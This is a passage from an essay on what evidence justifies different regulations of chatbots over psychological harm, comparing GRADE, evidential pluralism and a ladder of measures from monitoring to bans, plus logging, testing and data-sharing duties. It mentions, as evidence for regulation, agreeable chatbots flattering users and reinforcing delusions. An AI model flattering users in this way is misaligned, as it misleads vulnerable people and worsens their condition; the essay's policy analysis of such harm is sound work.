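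Registries collect complaints without a comparison group, and complaints rise with publicity. A lawyer might also quote a registry entry as if it were a finding, and a company's secrecy does not make an accusation true. But the lower standard is for testing remedies, and a randomised test of a safer setting would supply the missing comparison. The proposal is therefore persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, but much less so for bans.

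During the COVID-19 pandemic, Przybylski helped write a more cautious proposal, *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* (IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), which adapted a nine-level scale that NASA uses for new technology. Researchers work with the people affected to define the problem at level 1, review existing studies for bias at level 3, pilot a remedy at level 6 and test it in varied settings at levels 7 and 8. The remedy is ready for use in a crisis only at level 9. IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues describe advice based on level 3 or below as educated guesses.

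Sceptics ask for preregistered and replicated effects because they don't want legislators to rely on findings that, like ego depletion, later fail to replicate. The history of genetics supports their caution. A study of 52 patients created great interest in a link between one gene and depression, but later replication attempts contradicted it.

*Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets, but still useful* replies that governments in a crisis have to act, whereas nobody has to launch a rocket, and that imperfect research is a better guide than intuition. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because most decisions about them can wait longer than decisions in a pandemic. A better argument is that some harms are too rare to replicate in an experiment. Sceptics can reasonably demand replication for claims about attachment or thinking skills, which researchers can test in a few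 hundred or a few thousand people, but demanding it for suicide would postpone action almost indefinitely.

Medical guideline panels often use GRADE, a system that separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* explains its four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Panels lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecision or indirect evidence, and can raise an observational study's rating for a large effect or one that grows with the dose.

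The four-week trial of warmer and colder versions of Llama would start with a rating of high. A panel advising on teenagers and ChatGPT would probably lower that rating by at least one level, because the trial's participants were adults using a different model. The hospital records on delusions would start at low and probably fall to very low.

Clinical guideline panels should not usually make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, but they often do. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* examined 202 recommendations from eight national guidelines. Almost three quarters were strong, and 64 percent of the strong ones rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Most of the strong recommendations based on such evidence fitted one of five recognised exceptions, such as life-threatening situations,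 but none of the guidelines explained this. Legislators who act on weak evidence should state why they think it is enough.

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that GRADE's preference for trials is also open to criticism. Evidence of a modest effect on suicide might never be rated above low, because a trial large enough to measure the effect would be very hard to run. A low rating is therefore not evidence of safety.

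Another standard requires causal claims in health to have evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome. Russo and Williamson (2007) argued for this standard in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend a developed form of it in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* They point out that reverse causation or chance can produce a correlation, so researchers should also look for a mechanism that could explain a correlation of the observed size.

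Opponents reply that doctors have often gone wrong by relying on mechanisms, as when they recommended putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. The philosopher Alex Broadbent calls finding the mechanism "a good goal, but a lousy method." American regulators gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, largely on mechanistic evidence, and its maker later abandoned it. Jones and colleagues answer that requiring both kinds of evidence raises the standard, and that a promising mechanism alone could not have established that aducanumab worked.

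That is a good reason not to accept the dopamine theory as proof that chatbots cause psychosis. But requiring both for every public measure would be too strict, since Doll and Hill's findings on smoking justified a warning before anyone understood the mechanism. The requirement suits a court deciding whether a product can cause an illness better than it suits a legislature considering a label.

### A ladder of measures

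The table combines these standards. Each measure, from monitoring to a ban, generally burdens users more than the one before, so it needs stronger evidence.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence it reasonably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and data access | Company staff time and some risk to privacy | Credible reports of serious harm, or a plausible way it could happen |
| Warning | Needless worry, and people put off a helpful product | Several kinds of evidence that the risk is real, even if nobody knows its size |
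| Safer default setting | Inconvenience for users who prefer the old one | An experiment showing that the setting affects a step towards the harm |
| Age limit | Lost access for a whole age group, and age checks for adults | Studies of that age group showing more harm than benefit, and signs that the limit would work |
| Ban | Lost benefits for everyone | Replicated evidence of serious harm that milder measures cannot prevent |
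| Damages | A company may pay for an injury it did not cause | Proof, on the civil standard, that its wrongful conduct injured this person |

Damages come last because they require proof about one person, not because they are harsher than a ban. A court can award damages to someone injured by a useful product and still leave the product on sale, as often happens with medicines.

Evidence can justify monitoring without showing an injury. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence-based policy can also draw on simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions. By that standard, Transluce's simulated conversations with users in crisis are a good reason to monitor real conversations.

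The claim that agreeable chatbots worsen existing delusions is probably true of some patients, given the case reports, the hospital records and the experiment in which flattery made people surer of themselves. Nobody knows how many patients are affected, so the size of *B* is more uncertain than the probability that the claim is true.

This evidence supports monitoring and a warning that chatbots may reinforce delusions. A warning would achieve little if people who are losing touch with reality ignore it, so a state should test whether anyone who sees it acts differently. The case for a less flattering default is promising but incomplete, because the flattery experiment was about personal quarrels. A company could adopt such a default now, but a state that required one would face the objection that it was regulating speech. An age limit would not have protected Jacob Irwin or Allan Brooks,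 who were adults. Justifying a ban would require evidence that milder measures had failed, and damages would depend on each plaintiff's records.

The evidence for Florida's claim that ChatGPT users have lost critical thinking skills supports only a weaker measure. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) looked specifically for harms, yet it describes the research on AI as "nascent" and dominated by theoretical papers and studies that took measurements only once. A mandatory health warning would tell hundreds of millions of people about an injury that researchers have not shown to exist. But if the claim is true, the total harm could be very large, so a proper study is worth funding now.

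Legislators should be ready to either tighten or loosen a law as the evidence changes. *Needs-guided engineering for adolescent mental health* (2026) recommends choosing among four options at each stage of developing a digital mental health tool: proceed, refine the tool, replace it with something simpler, or pause. A chatbot law could require the same choice after two years and specify in advance what evidence would justify each option.

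### When only the company holds the data

Weak evidence can be a reason to adopt some regulations rather than delay them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. The paper argues that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules that produce information.

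They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, reports on a product's effects after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union required reports after release. For psychological harm, three duties would be especially useful:

- Logging: keep a record of the model version, memory settings and safety filters behind each conversation, and of how often the company's systems detect a crisis.
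- Testing: give safety changes to a random half of users first where that is ethical, and register the planned analysis in advance.
- Sharing: report serious incidents, publish null results as well as alarming ones, and let independent researchers study the data under secure conditions.

Without a duty to test for harm, companies have a reason not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible defect in an email, an opposing lawyer may later use it. A company that studies whether its chatbot harms people creates evidence against itself, which gives an advantage to rivals that don't study this. A testing duty for every large company would remove that advantage.

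Families also need access to data held by technology companies. Ian Russell's 14-year-old daughter Molly died by suicide in 2017, and technology companies took years to give a coroner data about her final months, according to Consumer Reports. The coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death.

Companies may object that these duties are burdensome and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper's team answers that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if legislators go further because of the information, it has served its purpose. Both answers are reasonable, but the team focuses mainly on documents about models. Chat logs contain confessions that users may have made to nobody else, so sharing them puts users' privacy at risk. Researchers should receive the least identifying data that can answer their question and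 obtain consent before linking conversations to medical records.

More data does not guarantee better decisions either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture," in which regulated companies gain influence through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A regulator therefore needs its own statisticians and the power to specify which tables a company must produce.

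If a company refuses to share its data, a regulator can treat the refusal as weak evidence of harm. Suppose the regulator puts the chance that a product is harmful at 30 percent. It expects the company to withhold its data 80 percent of the time if the data show harm, and 40 percent of the time if they don't, perhaps to protect privacy. A refusal then raises the chance of harm to 46 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.52). That is far above the example's threshold for a warning, but below both the threshold for a ban and the civil standard of proof.

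In court, the fairest arrangement is to split the burden. A plaintiff such as Irwin knows what happened to him, but only OpenAI knows how its model treated millions of other users. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, the company should have to produce its records and tests, while he keeps the burden of persuading the jury. American federal judges can already tell jurors to presume that electronic records were unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed them. That penalty can't apply to data the company never collected, so the logging duty has to be in place beforehand.

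The European Union's 2024 product liability directive goes further by requiring courts to presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to. The company can rebut this presumption, and the claimant usually still has to prove that the defect caused the injury.

A regulator could require a study large enough to detect a harm of a stated size. Even a trial with 390,000 people in each group, enough to detect a modest rise in psychosis, would involve less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. Requiring companies to prove that a chatbot is harmless would go too far, because no study can rule out every harm.
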